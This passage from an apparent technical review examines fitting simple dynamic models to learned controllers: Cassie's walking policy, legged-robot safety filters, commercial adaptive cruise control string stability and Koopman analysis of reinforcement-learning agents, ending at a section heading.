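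In the example that Li and colleagues show, the 500-second test signal consisted of 200 seconds of random steps, 200 seconds of random ramps, and a 100-second chirp that rose from 0 to 1 Hz. The other three commands stayed constant. Random commands could make a real Cassie fall, so the researchers ran the tests in simulation. They used a different simulator from the one used for training, which helps guard against results that depend on the training simulator's quirks. The tests can't show that the physical robot would respond in the same way.

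They then looked for the simplest linear model that fitted each output well. For forward speed it was

Y(s)/U(s) = (0.4694s² + 6.089s + 8.697)/(s³ + 6.432s² + 11.03s + 8.274).

Multiplying by s means taking a rate of change, so s plays the role in continuous time that z played for the cruise-control car. A continuous-time model is stable if all its poles have negative real parts. This model's poles are near −4.3 and −1.05 ± 0.90i, so it is stable. The first pole represents a part of the response that is nearly gone after a second. The other two represent an oscillation with a seven-second cycle that shrinks by about 65% every second, so it has mostly died out before it can swing back.

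The linear model is a compact description of a network with more than 260,000 weights. Setting s to zero gives its steady response to a constant command, 8.697/8.274, or about 1.05. If the robot is told to speed up by one metre per second, the model predicts that its speed will rise by 0.77 metres per second in the first second, peak at an increase of about 1.10 after 2.6 seconds, and settle at an increase of 1.05, slightly more than commanded.

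| Output | Fit | Fit after filtering the measurement | Steady-state gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 79.67% | | 1.05 |
| Sideways speed | 55.87% | 83.03% | 0.61 |
| Height | 85.67% | | 0.98 |
| Turning rate | 65.58% | 81.77% | 0.92 |

The gains in the last column follow from the published equations. The gain for sideways speed implies that a robot commanded to step sideways at 0.3 metres per second should settle at only about 0.18.

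The fit is 100% minus the typical error, expressed as a percentage of the output's typical variation about its mean. At a fit of 80%, the errors are a fifth as large as the variation, and the model explains 96% of the variance. Li and colleagues attribute the poor sideways score to a large side-to-side oscillation of the body. When they filtered the measured speed with a cutoff of 5 Hz, the same model scored 83.03%.

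### Where the linear model stops working

Li and colleagues found by inspection that, during the chirp, the fit got worse above about 0.6 Hz for every output except height. They point out that each of Cassie's feet steps at 1.25 Hz, about twice this limit, and suggest that the policy can't change its walking speed faster than it can complete a full cycle of two steps.

Sampling theory makes this plausible, because something that can change only 1.25 times a second cannot follow a sine wave faster than 0.625 Hz. The explanation also fits height, which the robot can change at any moment by bending its standing leg. But there is only one limit and one stepping rate to compare, so they might agree by chance. This would be easy to check with a policy that steps faster, which ought to have a higher limit.

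The second claim was that the four commands work independently. Under an earlier, hand-designed controller, they were so tightly coupled that a plan which ignored the coupling could make Cassie fall. To test the learned policy, Li and colleagues fitted each model while holding the other commands constant, then added a chirp to a second command and checked whether the model still predicted the output it was fitted to. Figures in brackets use only the part of the test below 0.6 Hz.

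| Model | Fit alone | With forward chirp | With sideways chirp | With height chirp | With turning chirp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 82.86% | | 78.81% | 66.17% | 57.98% (67.88%) |
| Sideways speed | 80.08% | 45.65% (69.36%) | | 80.65% | 77.76% |
| Height | 83.19% | 47.85% (54.29%) | 81.12% | | 80.11% |
| Turning rate | 83.60% | 53.87% (61.75%) | 79.39% | 74.50% | |

Sideways speed, height and turning rate look nearly independent of one another, but forward speed seems less independent. Li and colleagues call the system decoupled for slow commands because the bracketed scores stay above 50%, which seems generous. When forward speed varies slowly, the typical error of the height model is 46% of the variation, compared with 17% when forward speed is constant. This doesn't make the robot nonlinear, since a linear model could include the effect of forward speed on height, which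 the four separate equations leave out.

The researchers also compared four policies on sideways speed.

| Policy | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 400 million samples from scratch | Close to linear below 0.6 Hz |
| 2 | Policy 1 plus 30 million samples with a new reward, stopped midway | Least linear, especially above 0.6 Hz |
| 3 | Policy 2 continued to 100 million samples | Clearly linear |
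| 4 | 400 million samples from scratch, with the two-second encoder and another reward | Close to linear below 0.6 Hz |

The paper proposes that linearity could be a sign that training has converged. The evidence is thin, because it rests on one half-trained policy and one of the four outputs. Policies 2 and 3 also descend from Policy 1, so the four policies come from only two independent training runs.

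Policies that behaved linearly in one respect could still differ in others. For the version without the encoder, the models of forward and sideways speed had zeros (values of s at which the transfer function's numerator vanishes) with positive real parts. Such a system can start by moving the wrong way, like a cyclist who steers briefly left to turn right. All the poles were stable, but Li and colleagues warn that a planner for this policy needs more careful design.

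Li and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear network and a nonlinear robot may behave linearly together because reinforcement learning tends to linearise the systems it controls, though they note that they did not reward linearity. The linearity may instead arise because the training rewarded the robot for matching its commands. When a robot matches slow commands, its output roughly equals its input, which is already a linear relationship. The crossover model of human pilots is simple for a similar reason, since good tracking leaves few alternatives for how pilot and aircraft behave together. If this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect linearity in tasks without a command to follow, such as getting up after a fall. Li and colleagues also caution that the method may work only for systems that a suitable controller can make linear.

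### How far ahead the percentages reach

The fits seem to be forecasting scores, so it matters how far ahead each forecast goes. According to a figure caption, each prediction starts from one measurement and covers the next five samples. At 2,000 samples a second, that is 2.5 milliseconds, during which a walking robot's speed hardly changes. For a 1 Hz sine wave, a forecast of no change would score about 98%.

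By that standard, scores of 56–86% are surprisingly low. Fast vibration in the measurements may explain some of this. The predictions may also have made little use of the starting measurement. If a transfer function has no separate noise model, the standard prediction method ignores past outputs and uses only the command, whatever horizon the user selects. The visible errors above 0.6 Hz also suggest this, because 2.5-millisecond forecasts would have hidden them. If so, the models are better than the caption suggests.

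The published description doesn't make clear which reading is right. The planner described below forecasts two seconds ahead, 800 times the stated horizon, so the percentages are weak evidence about those forecasts until someone repeats the test at that range. The scores in the first table also seem to come from the recordings used for fitting. The runs with a second chirp are the clearest test on new data.

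### Steering around obstacles

Li and colleagues put the models to work in a planner. One part of it draws a path on a map. Another uses the linear equations to choose the next two seconds of commands. It treats the robot and each obstacle as upright cylinders and calculates

d = (distance between centres)² − (sum of radii)²,

which is positive as long as they don't touch. The planner could simply require d to stay positive, but then it might notice an obstacle too late to stop. It requires instead that d(next) ≥ α d(now), for some α between 0 and 1. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function. With α = 0.8, for example, a robot at d = 1 must still have at least 0.8 after one step and 0.64 after two, so it has to slow down as it approaches. The planner may relax α at a cost, though never so far that d becomes negative. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 Hz then smooths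 the commands, to keep them in the range where the models are roughly valid.

In a simulated course with two obstacles and a low arch between them, the robot reached about one metre per second and crouched to pass under the arch. Each two-second plan took 0.1–0.2 seconds to calculate, at least five times faster than with an earlier nonlinear model. The robot finished in about 25 seconds. The previous system took 50, but it also used a different walking controller, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the linear model. In five runs with randomised starting conditions, the robot never touched an obstacle.

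This is convincing as engineering, but the claim that the model provides safety guarantees is not, at least for the robot itself. The barrier condition only guarantees that the trajectory predicted by the four equations will avoid the cylinders. Li and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the equations and the robot, and describe designing a planner provably robust to it as an open problem. They added a safety buffer around the obstacles instead, but didn't derive the bound on model error needed to show that the buffer is big enough. Five runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

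The stable poles describe how Cassie responds to moderate commands, but they can't be used to predict how hard a push it would survive. The fitting procedure was free to return unstable models and returned only stable ones. However, the data came from a robot that stayed on its feet, and a model whose output grows without limit would fit such data badly. The four outputs also don't include the lean of the torso or the position of the feet, on which a fall largely depends.

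### Better models and more predictable robots

Later researchers have worked on the weak points of the Cassie study, starting with turning. A robot's position on the floor depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so no linear equation in position, heading and speed can describe a curved path exactly. Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Navigation of Bipedal Robots via Koopman Operator-Based Model Predictive Control*, deal with this by adding more quantities to the state. The idea is easiest to see in a small example. The equations

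x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + x(t)²

are nonlinear. If we define a third quantity z = x², then z(t+1) = 0.81z(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + z(t), and all three equations are linear. For a walking robot such a trick is only approximate. Kim and colleagues used powers up to the third, products and trigonometric functions of the state of a humanoid controlled by a learned policy, and fitted a linear model to the enlarged list.

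The models all started with prediction errors of about 0.15. After 12 steps, or six seconds, the error had grown to 0.37 for the enlarged linear model, 0.52 for an ordinary linear one and 0.55 for a neural network. The neural network was also the worst model for planning, because it made the optimisation so nonlinear that the solver couldn't find steady solutions in time.

In corridors, the robot succeeded about equally often with the enlarged and ordinary linear models (75–80%). In two mazes with many turns, it succeeded in 80% and 100% of runs with the enlarged model, and in 40% and 20% with the ordinary one. Each environment was tested with only five pairs of start and goal positions. A run counted as a success if the robot arrived in time, even if it had minor collisions, so the percentages don't measure how often it travelled safely. Kim and colleagues expect that the model could fail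 badly in unfamiliar environments and suggest pairing it with further safety mechanisms.

A more radical approach is to train the policy to be predictable as well as to walk, as *ReCo* (Sima, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did for a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back. The policy received more reward if the robot's speed followed a prescribed smooth curve after each command and settled at the commanded value. It lost reward if robots with different payloads, friction or motor strength responded differently to the same commands, or if the gait's rhythm varied from cycle to cycle.

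With such a policy, a very simple model will do. For each speed command c, Sima and colleagues fitted

rate of change of v = (kc − v)/τ,

where k is the steady-state gain and τ the time the robot takes to cover about 63% of the remaining gap. Height, pitch and roll get an extra wave that repeats with the gait. The test signals were again steps, ramps and chirps, but the fit minimised errors over many steps, and the evaluation used 36 new command sequences.

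For predictions one second ahead, made without correction from intermediate measurements, the mean squared error was 4.3% of the variance for the predictable policy and 11.0% for an ordinary one. On the scale used in the Cassie study, these would be fits of roughly 79% and 67%. The errors were almost the same at half a second.

The planner moves the legs and arm together to keep the end of the arm on a path. Sima and colleagues measured its average position error in simulation with and without each component.

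| | Planner assumes instant response | Planner uses the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 25.7 cm | 23.2 cm |
| Predictable policy | 16.6 cm | 13.5 cm |

Most of the improvement came from the training. Identification reduced the position error by 2.5 centimetres with the ordinary policy and 3.1 with the predictable one. In both cases it increased the arm's orientation error by about two degrees, perhaps because the separate equations leave out interactions between movements. On uneven ground, the full system completed 75 of 100 runs and fell three times, while the best alternative completed 42. Half of the runs included a brief push. On the physical robot, with cameras tracking its position, the average error was 7.6 centimetres. *RACER* (2026) applies a similar approach to racing with a wheeled quadruped. It rewards the learned controller for imitating a simple unicycle model,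 and a learned correction, updated on the real robot, accounts for the remaining difference.

This approach requires control over training, which someone who receives a finished policy doesn't have. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Zongtan Li, 2026) studied that situation in simulation, using publicly available policies for two quadrupeds and a humanoid. The response model was learned and nonlinear, and its inputs included the robot's observations as well as the command. For the Go2 quadruped, it explained 93–94% of the variance in how far the robot moved and turned over the next 16 steps, and about 75% of the variance in effort.

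The choice of data mattered as much as the choice of model. Zongtan Li kept the stumbles and slips in the recordings. A model trained only on segments of good walking predicted sideways movement with an R² of −1.9, far worse than always guessing the average, which scores 0. Other models fitted only to a robot's best behaviour will probably do similarly badly.

Accurate forecasts didn't produce a better controller. Using the model to pick efficient commands cut mechanical work by about 5% compared with sending the original commands. Multiplying every command by 0.9, which needs no model, saved slightly more. In an earlier check with ten independent groups of starting states, the best choice among three command scales would have saved 5.2%, but a learned selector recovered only 0.55% beyond a random mixture of the same commands. Its error in estimating the effect of changing a command was 11.6%,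 larger than the effect itself. To choose between commands, a model has to predict small differences between their outcomes, and a high overall score is little evidence that it can.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the planner and the robot, or between the policy and the motors, and changes an instruction only when a model predicts trouble, so its value depends on that model. One option is to derive the model from physics and leave out the policy. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) describes the humanoid Digit as a pendulum that pivots on the standing foot. Given where the next foot lands, the pendulum equations predict the body's position and momentum at the end of the following step.

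The policy chooses the landing spot. If that spot would break a barrier condition, the filter moves the foot to the nearest one that satisfies it. One condition keeps the feet at least eight centimetres apart. The margin above eight centimetres may shrink by no more than a set fraction per step, the same kind of limit as in the Cassie planner. Each condition reduces to one or two allowed intervals, so the calculation is trivial. Paredes and Hereid also used the conditions in training, penalising steps that the pendulum model predicted to be unsafe.

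Paredes and Hereid tested four combinations of the filter and the training penalty in simulation, with repeated pushes of 300 newtons forward and 300 sideways. They scored each policy by adding up the depth of all its violations of the eight-centimetre limit, scaled so that the worst policy scored 1. The filter alone reduced the score to 0.23 and the training penalty alone to 0.13. Together they reduced it to zero, but caused larger swings in sideways speed. These results come from a single trial on flat ground. Violations occurred with the filter alone even though it approved only steps that were safe for the pendulum. Paredes and Hereid attribute them to the low-level controller, which doesn't always put the foot where the filter specified. They state that the certificate covers the pendulum and that they evaluated the full robot only by experiment.

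The opposite choice is to use no simplified model and run the policy itself in a full physics simulator, which is possible if its software is available. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Go2 robot whose policy accepts target positions for the feet. The filter simulates the next five footsteps using the policy. If any part of the robot would hit an obstacle, the filter tries 512 variations of the footsteps in parallel, improves on the best ones over three rounds, and sends the first result to the policy. It replans about three times a second, while the policy runs 50 times a second.

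In cluttered simulated scenes, the robot touched obstacles during about 30 time steps per run, fewer than with two filters that approximated it as a unicycle. In one version, going from three rounds of search to six reduced the violations in the planned footsteps but raised the actual contacts from 28.6 to 45.8. The calculation then took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26, and the robot had already moved by the time it finished. A linear model is attractive here because it is quick to evaluate.

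Shirwatkar and colleagues report that all their runs on a physical Go2 finished successfully, with the optimiser running on an external computer. They claim no theoretical guarantee. The filter requires the position and shape of every obstacle, and its search may miss a safe route. Most of the remaining contacts happened because a leg hit something in mid-swing or the policy added a step. The filter also needs a simulator that matches the robot's body, so an engineer who avoids identifying the closed loop may still have to identify the plant.

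## Can road tests show how a car's automated driving will behave in traffic?

Outside researchers can rarely run a commercial car's driving software in a simulator, but they can drive in front of the car, vary their own speed and record how the car responds. This tests the closed loop of controller and vehicle. If a model fits the recording well, the researchers can use it to predict what they haven't measured, such as how a line of twenty of these cars would behave.

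### Disturbances that grow from car to car

Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 2 metres per second. If each following car slows by 10% less than the one ahead, the disturbance fades as it travels back, and the line is string stable. If each slows by 10% more, the twentieth car slows by about 12 metres per second, and the line is string unstable. In both cases each car may return to a steady speed afterwards, so a line of individually stable cars can still be string unstable.

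String-unstable driving can cause phantom traffic jams, which form without an accident or a bottleneck. Human drivers produce them too. *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, by Stern, Gunter and Work, describes experiments in which people drove around a circular track. They started evenly spaced and at the same speed, but soon formed stop-and-go waves.

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an empty road and keeps a chosen distance behind a slower car. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* that the factory software is proprietary, so outsiders have to treat it as a black box. The part that plans the car's speed is usually a linear rule or, more recently, an optimisation over the next few seconds. The 2018 controllers described below probably weren't learned, but researchers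 could test a learned one in the same way.

### Seven cruise controllers

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, recording over 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car followed four speed profiles:

- It alternated between 55 and 49 mph, then between 55 and 45, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds.
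- It went up and down between 35 and 55 mph in steps of 5 mph, holding each speed for a minute.
- It did the same between 65 and 75 mph.
- It dropped suddenly from 55 mph by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph, for five seconds at a time.

The researchers described the following car by

dv/dt = k₁[g(t − τ) − η − t_h v(t)] + k₂[v_lead(t − τ) − v(t)],

where v is its speed and g the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap is η metres plus the distance the car covers in t_h seconds. The car accelerates when the gap is larger than that, with strength k₁, and when the lead car is faster, with strength k₂. Its information about the lead car is τ seconds old.

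They fitted the five parameters for each model at its shortest and longest gap settings, using only the first half of the 6 mph oscillation. On the remaining data, typical speed errors were between 0.1 and 0.76 metres per second, and were generally largest in the sudden drops. The largest gap error, 9.5 metres, came from a hybrid that braked well but accelerated modestly, an asymmetry that a linear model can't represent.

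All 14 fitted models were string unstable. The reason is easiest to see without the delay. Let the lead car's speed vary around a steady value as a sine wave of frequency ω, and let U and V be the complex numbers that describe the speed variations of the lead car and the follower. The gap is the running total of the speed difference, so it varies by (U − V)/(jω). Putting this into the equation with τ = 0 gives

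V/U = (k₁ + jωk₂)/(k₁ − ω² + jω(k₂ + k₁t_h)).

The disturbance doesn't grow if this ratio has a magnitude of at most one, which means

k₁² + ω²k₂² ≤ (k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₂ + k₁t_h)².

Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

0 ≤ ω² + k₁(k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h − 2).

This must hold at every frequency, however low, so string stability requires

k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h ≥ 2.

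For the study's Vehicle A, the fit at the shortest gap setting gave k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and t_h = 0.819. The left side is then 0.035 + 0.554, or about 0.59. With the same k₁ and k₂, the car would have to keep a gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8 to reach 2. Across all 14 fits, the sum lies between 0.30 and 0.89, less than half of the required 2.

The delay makes the threshold harder to meet, raising it for very slow disturbances from 2 to 2 + 2τ(k₂ + k₁t_h), which is 2.7 for Vehicle A with its fitted delay of 0.95 seconds. The delay also makes disturbances grow faster. At the worst frequency, the model of Vehicle A amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead by 13% without the delay and by 28% with it. Over seven cars, the changes grow by factors of 2.4 and 5.6. Three of the 14 fitted delays were above 0.99 seconds, just under the researchers' limit of one second, so longer delays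 might have fitted the data better.

When the condition is not met, the inequality before it fails only at small ω, so only slow disturbances grow. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied a 2015 electric car in this way in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. The fitted model amplified speed changes with cycles longer than about 18 seconds at the car's shortest gap setting, and longer than 53 seconds at its longest. When they simulated sudden braking at the longest setting, the disturbance shrank over the first cars of a 15-car line but eventually grew in lines of more than 30. A test with a few cars, or with only quick changes of speed, could therefore make an unstable system look stable.

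### Eight cars in a row

The finding about the seven 2018 models came from two-car tests. To check it, Gunter and colleagues had seven cars of one model, Vehicle A, follow a computer-controlled lead car at the shortest gap setting. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last car slowed by 25 mph. Its speed fell below 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the system returned control to the driver.

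Given the same movements of the lead car, the fitted model predicted that the last car would slow to just under 15 metres per second. (The paper also gives the simulated slowdown as 21 mph, which is more than this speed implies.) The model correctly predicted that the disturbance would grow, but it underestimated the danger, since the cruise control would have stayed on at the predicted speed.

One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the model to a lead car travelling between 49 and 55 mph, but the last car in the line slowed to half that speed. Zhou and colleagues studied Openpilot, open-source software that can replace the factory controller in many cars, and found that its gains change with speed. The fitted model uses constant gains.

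A model like the one above mainly describes the planner and assumes that the low-level controller, which works the accelerator and brakes, carries out the plan perfectly. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, however, a slow low-level controller could make a car string unstable even when the planner was string stable. This is partly because the controller adds up past speed errors and then overshoots while correcting them, an effect they also recorded on a real Honda Civic.

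Only Vehicle A took part in the eight-car test, so the evidence for the other six models is indirect. The results also don't show that cruise control is worse than human driving, which is often string unstable as well. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

### Could a string-stable model fit the same recordings?

The conclusion depends on the fitted parameters, so it matters how well the recordings determine them. In *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (2021), Wang, Delle Monache and Work examined four common models. The first is the model above without τ and η. In the second, the optimal velocity model, the car approaches a speed that depends on the gap. The third, the intelligent driver model, treats acceleration and braking differently, as people do. In the fourth, the follow-the-leader model, the car's acceleration is C(v_lead − v)/g^γ.

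All four models are structurally identifiable from almost any starting point, even if the researcher records only the gap. But road tests often begin at one of the exceptions, with the follower already at its steady speed and distance. If the lead car then holds its speed, the follower has nothing to correct, and any values of k₁ and k₂ would fit the data. Varying the lead car's speed solves this problem for the first three models, much as a persistently exciting signal does for linear models in general.

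For the follow-the-leader model, Wang and colleagues report that no input works from such a start. This seems too pessimistic in theory, because their test uses only the first few derivatives at the starting instant, and γ can be recovered from a later derivative. But C and γ are still hard to tell apart in practice, because they affect the motion only through C/g^γ, which hardly changes unless the gap g does. In a simulation that began with a 73-metre gap, C = 130 with γ = 1 and C = 600 with γ = 1.36 produced practically the same motion, since both pairs make C/g^γ about 1.8 at that gap.

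The first model has a less obvious blind spot. Let e = g − t_h v be the error in the gap. Its rate of change is

de/dt = (1 − k₂t_h)(v_lead − v) − k₁t_h e.

If k₂t_h = 1, the first term disappears, and an error that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the lead car does. Since k₁ multiplies only this error, k₁ = 1 and k₁ = 0.001 then give identical recordings. This ambiguity wouldn't affect whether the car is judged string stable, because 2k₂t_h = 2 satisfies the delay-free condition for any k₁. It also doesn't apply to the seven cars, whose fitted values of k₂t_h were 0.13–0.41.

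Measurement noise makes further sets of parameters plausible. But the parameters needn't be unique to show that a car is string-unstable, as long as no string-stable set fits nearly as well. Stern and colleagues tested this with the recordings of the 2015 electric car by fitting the model twice, allowing only string-stable parameters the second time.

| Gap setting | Model | Typical speed error | Typical gap error |
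|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Best fit (unstable) | 0.23 m/s | 1.51 m |
| Shortest | Best string-stable fit | 0.29 m/s | 3.58 m |
| Longest | Best fit (unstable) | 0.28 m/s | 3.00 m |
| Longest | Best string-stable fit | 0.30 m/s | 6.85 m |

Requiring the model to be string stable raised its speed error by 26% at the shortest following setting and 7% at the longest. At the shortest setting, the real car overshot when the lead car changed speed. The unstable model reproduced this overshoot while the stable model only copied the lead car's speed, which is good evidence that the real car was string unstable at that setting.

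The case is weaker at the longest setting, where the two models fit the speeds almost equally well. The string-stable model's gap error was more than double the other's, but both models were fitted to minimise only the speed error. Another string-stable model might have matched the gaps much better while fitting the speeds only slightly worse.

### When the car switches between behaviours

Driving through town is more complex than following another car, because the car must also stop at lights, start again and decide which of these to do. In *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a Tesla Model Y at junctions in Wisconsin. They studied a driver-assistance feature that is separate from Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), and they don't say how much of the feature's control is learned.

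They used the equation

dv/dt = α[V(g) − v] + β(v_lead − v),

in which the desired speed V rises with the gap and levels off at the set maximum. To apply it to stopping, they placed an imaginary stationary car at the stop line. For acceleration, they placed one infinitely far ahead. They then fitted each kind of behaviour separately.

| Behaviour | α | β | Typical speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.67 m/s |
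| Accelerating | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.24 m/s |
| Ordinary following | 0.02–0.03 | 1.7–3.4 | 0.93 m/s |
| Following through a junction | 0.003–0.09 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.25–0.36 m/s |

The fitted value of α was eight times larger for stopping than for accelerating in the same car. The study reports no test on recordings left out of the fits, so errors on new journeys may be larger. The figures for ordinary following also look odd, because three gap settings, recorded separately, have the same error to four decimal places.

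Switching between behaviours causes a more basic problem. At a green light, the Tesla follows a car ahead through the junction. If it detects no car ahead, it slows down and stops unless the driver presses the accelerator. In four trials with the speed set to 40 mph, the driver switched the system on at different distances behind a lead car. The Tesla followed the lead car through when the distance was about 40 or 60 metres, but stopped at the green light when it was about 90 or 150 metres. Li and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 90 metres, but these trials only place it between about 60 and 90.

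A single smooth model fitted to all four trials would tend to predict something in between, such as crossing the junction at half speed, which the car didn't do in any trial. A linear model fitted at 60 metres could accurately describe how the car follows the vehicle ahead without showing that it would stop if the gap were 30 metres longer. The model's average error might also look small, because a car spends most of its time away from such thresholds.

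Separate models describe each behaviour better, but forecasting also requires the rule for switching between behaviours. The switch depends on the traffic light, the driver's pedal and whether the system has detected a car ahead. The researchers sorted their recordings by behaviour before fitting the models, so the speed errors don't include mistakes about which behaviour comes next. Models of human pilots had the same weakness.

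### Driving learned from end to end

In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns camera images into driving decisions, without separate hand-written rules for each situation. The review *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) calls version 12 of Tesla's FSD, released in 2024, the company's first true end-to-end system. In *Article 39*, its case for approval in Europe, Tesla describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Tesla argues that such a system is incompatible with rules-based regulation, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

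A controller trained to imitate people's driving could reproduce their tendency to amplify disturbances. In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025), a learned model was string unstable at every steady speed, meaning that disturbances grew as they passed from car to car, until the training objective included string stability. As the weight on stability increased, the model's simulation error first fell and then rose, so extra stability made the model less realistic only beyond a certain point. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), which predicts how lines of vehicles move, also includes disturbance amplification in its training, because accuracy at each point doesn't ensure that the amplification is right.

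Whether FSD is string stable seems to be an open question, and published tests of string stability in any end-to-end system are hard to find. Such a test is feasible. *On-Road Testing to Characterize Speed-Following Behavior in Production Automated Vehicles* (2024), a study of energy use, describes drives in Tesla's Autopilot and FSD modes, as well as dedicated tests behind a lead car that made set speed changes.

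A car could keep its distance from the car ahead quite accurately and still react too weakly for string stability, so good results behind a single car wouldn't show how it will behave in traffic. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) measured how closely a learned system followed a car travelling below 6 metres per second, with a time gap of half a second. The delay-free condition for string stability at that gap is 0.25k₁ + k₂ ≥ 2. If k₁ is small, k₂ has to be nearly 2, about six times the value for Vehicle A.

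The five-parameter model may also omit inputs that affect how the car drives. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, version 14 of FSD keeps a compressed memory of several seconds of driving, so the same gap and speeds can lead to different actions. Its cameras also capture brake lights and traffic in other lanes. In a two-car test on an empty road, most of these inputs barely change, so a model fitted there could fail in dense traffic, where string stability matters most. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with other vehicles around the lead car.

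Existing recordings are a poor substitute for such tests. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) reports that this popular dataset cuts car-following episodes short, which is a serious limitation if the disturbances that grow have cycles of 20 seconds or more.

Engineers who design the controller can avoid some of these difficulties by building limits into it, which outsiders testing a finished car can't do. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (2026) adds a neural network to a conventional controller and limits how strongly the network can respond, which makes it possible to prove string stability.

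Road test results also apply only to the software version tested. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports changes to how the car parks, responds to emergency vehicles and handles rare situations. An update like this might not change car-following, but only a new test could confirm that. Each test of the 2015 electric car lasted 4 to 14 minutes, so repeating a few after every update would be practical.

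## What do fitted models reveal about reinforcement-learning agents?

Someone training an agent in a simulator can collect data more easily than an outsider testing a car on the road, because the simulator can log every state and action and the test is easy to repeat after each stage of training. Researchers have therefore begun fitting models to agents as they learn, hoping to detect changes in behaviour that the reward doesn't show.

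### Following functions of the state

The enlarged linear model that guided a humanoid through mazes uses Bernard Koopman's idea from the 1930s of tracking functions of the state instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator turns any function g of the state into another function, which gives the value g will have one step later. This operator is linear even if the system is not. For example, if h is another function of the state, the next value of 2g + 3h is always twice the next value of g plus three times the next value of h. However, an exact description usually needs infinitely many functions.

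Sometimes a few are enough. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, give an example with an input u:

p(t+1) = p(t) + q(t)² + u(t)

q(t+1) = 0.9q(t)

Treating the square as a third quantity, s = q², makes the system linear, as in the earlier example with x². Engineers call this lifting. The equations become s(t+1) = 0.81s(t) and p(t+1) = p(t) + s(t) + u(t).

The linear form is exact here because the input does not affect q. If the second equation were q(t+1) = 0.9q(t) + u(t), the next value of q² would be 0.81q² + 1.8qu + u², where the term 1.8qu is a product of state and input. Mezić and colleagues explain that only systems with a special structure like the first one have an exact linear form, so a Koopman model of a robot or a game is nearly always an approximation.

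Adding more functions can make the approximation worse, because the model then has to predict those functions too. In another example, a list of four functions gives a worst-case relative error of 4.8%. Adding the square of one state variable raises the error to 82.3%.

### Fitting the matrices

Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, describe the usual way to fit such a model. It has four steps:

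1. Put the recorded states in a matrix X, with one column for each time step, the states one step later in X′, and the inputs in U.
2. Use least squares to find the matrices A and B that make AX + BU as close as possible to X′.
3. Use a singular value decomposition, which ranks the patterns in the data by strength, to discard the weakest patterns and shrink the matrices.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of A, which are the poles of the fitted model.

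With one state and one input, the second step is the same as fitting a and b for the cruise-control car. For a nonlinear system, the columns of X hold the lifted state, which often combines the current state with several earlier ones.

### Three tasks, two training algorithms

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) applied this method to agents at several stages of training. The agents learned with PPO or A2C, two standard algorithms that make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

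| Task | Goal | Training epochs | Epochs between checkpoints | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 1,000 | 200 | 200 steps |
| Acrobot | Swing the end of a two-link arm above a line, using only the middle joint | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 steps |
| LunarLander | Land a craft on a target | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 steps |

Each algorithm had 25 training runs on each task. At every checkpoint, Redman recorded 100 new trials, fitted A and B, and calculated two measures.

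The first was the size of the largest eigenvalue of A. If it is below 1, every disturbance in the model eventually dies away. The second was the rank of the controllability matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], which is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can move the model's state. In the lifted example above, B, AB and A²B are all (1, 0, 0), so the input can move p but not q or q², and the rank is 1 out of a possible 3.

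The A2C agents' reward on CartPole hardly changed during the first 1,000 epochs, but late in that period the largest eigenvalue fell and the rank rose. Redman suspected that the agents were improving in a way the reward didn't show and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. The reward then began to rise and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

On LunarLander, agents trained with PPO earned higher rewards than those trained with A2C, and their fitted models had smaller eigenvalues and higher ranks. The models of the better Acrobot agents also had smaller eigenvalues and higher ranks, but Redman describes these agents as less stable, because the task rewards a brief, energetic swing rather than holding still.

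### Do the measures describe the agent?

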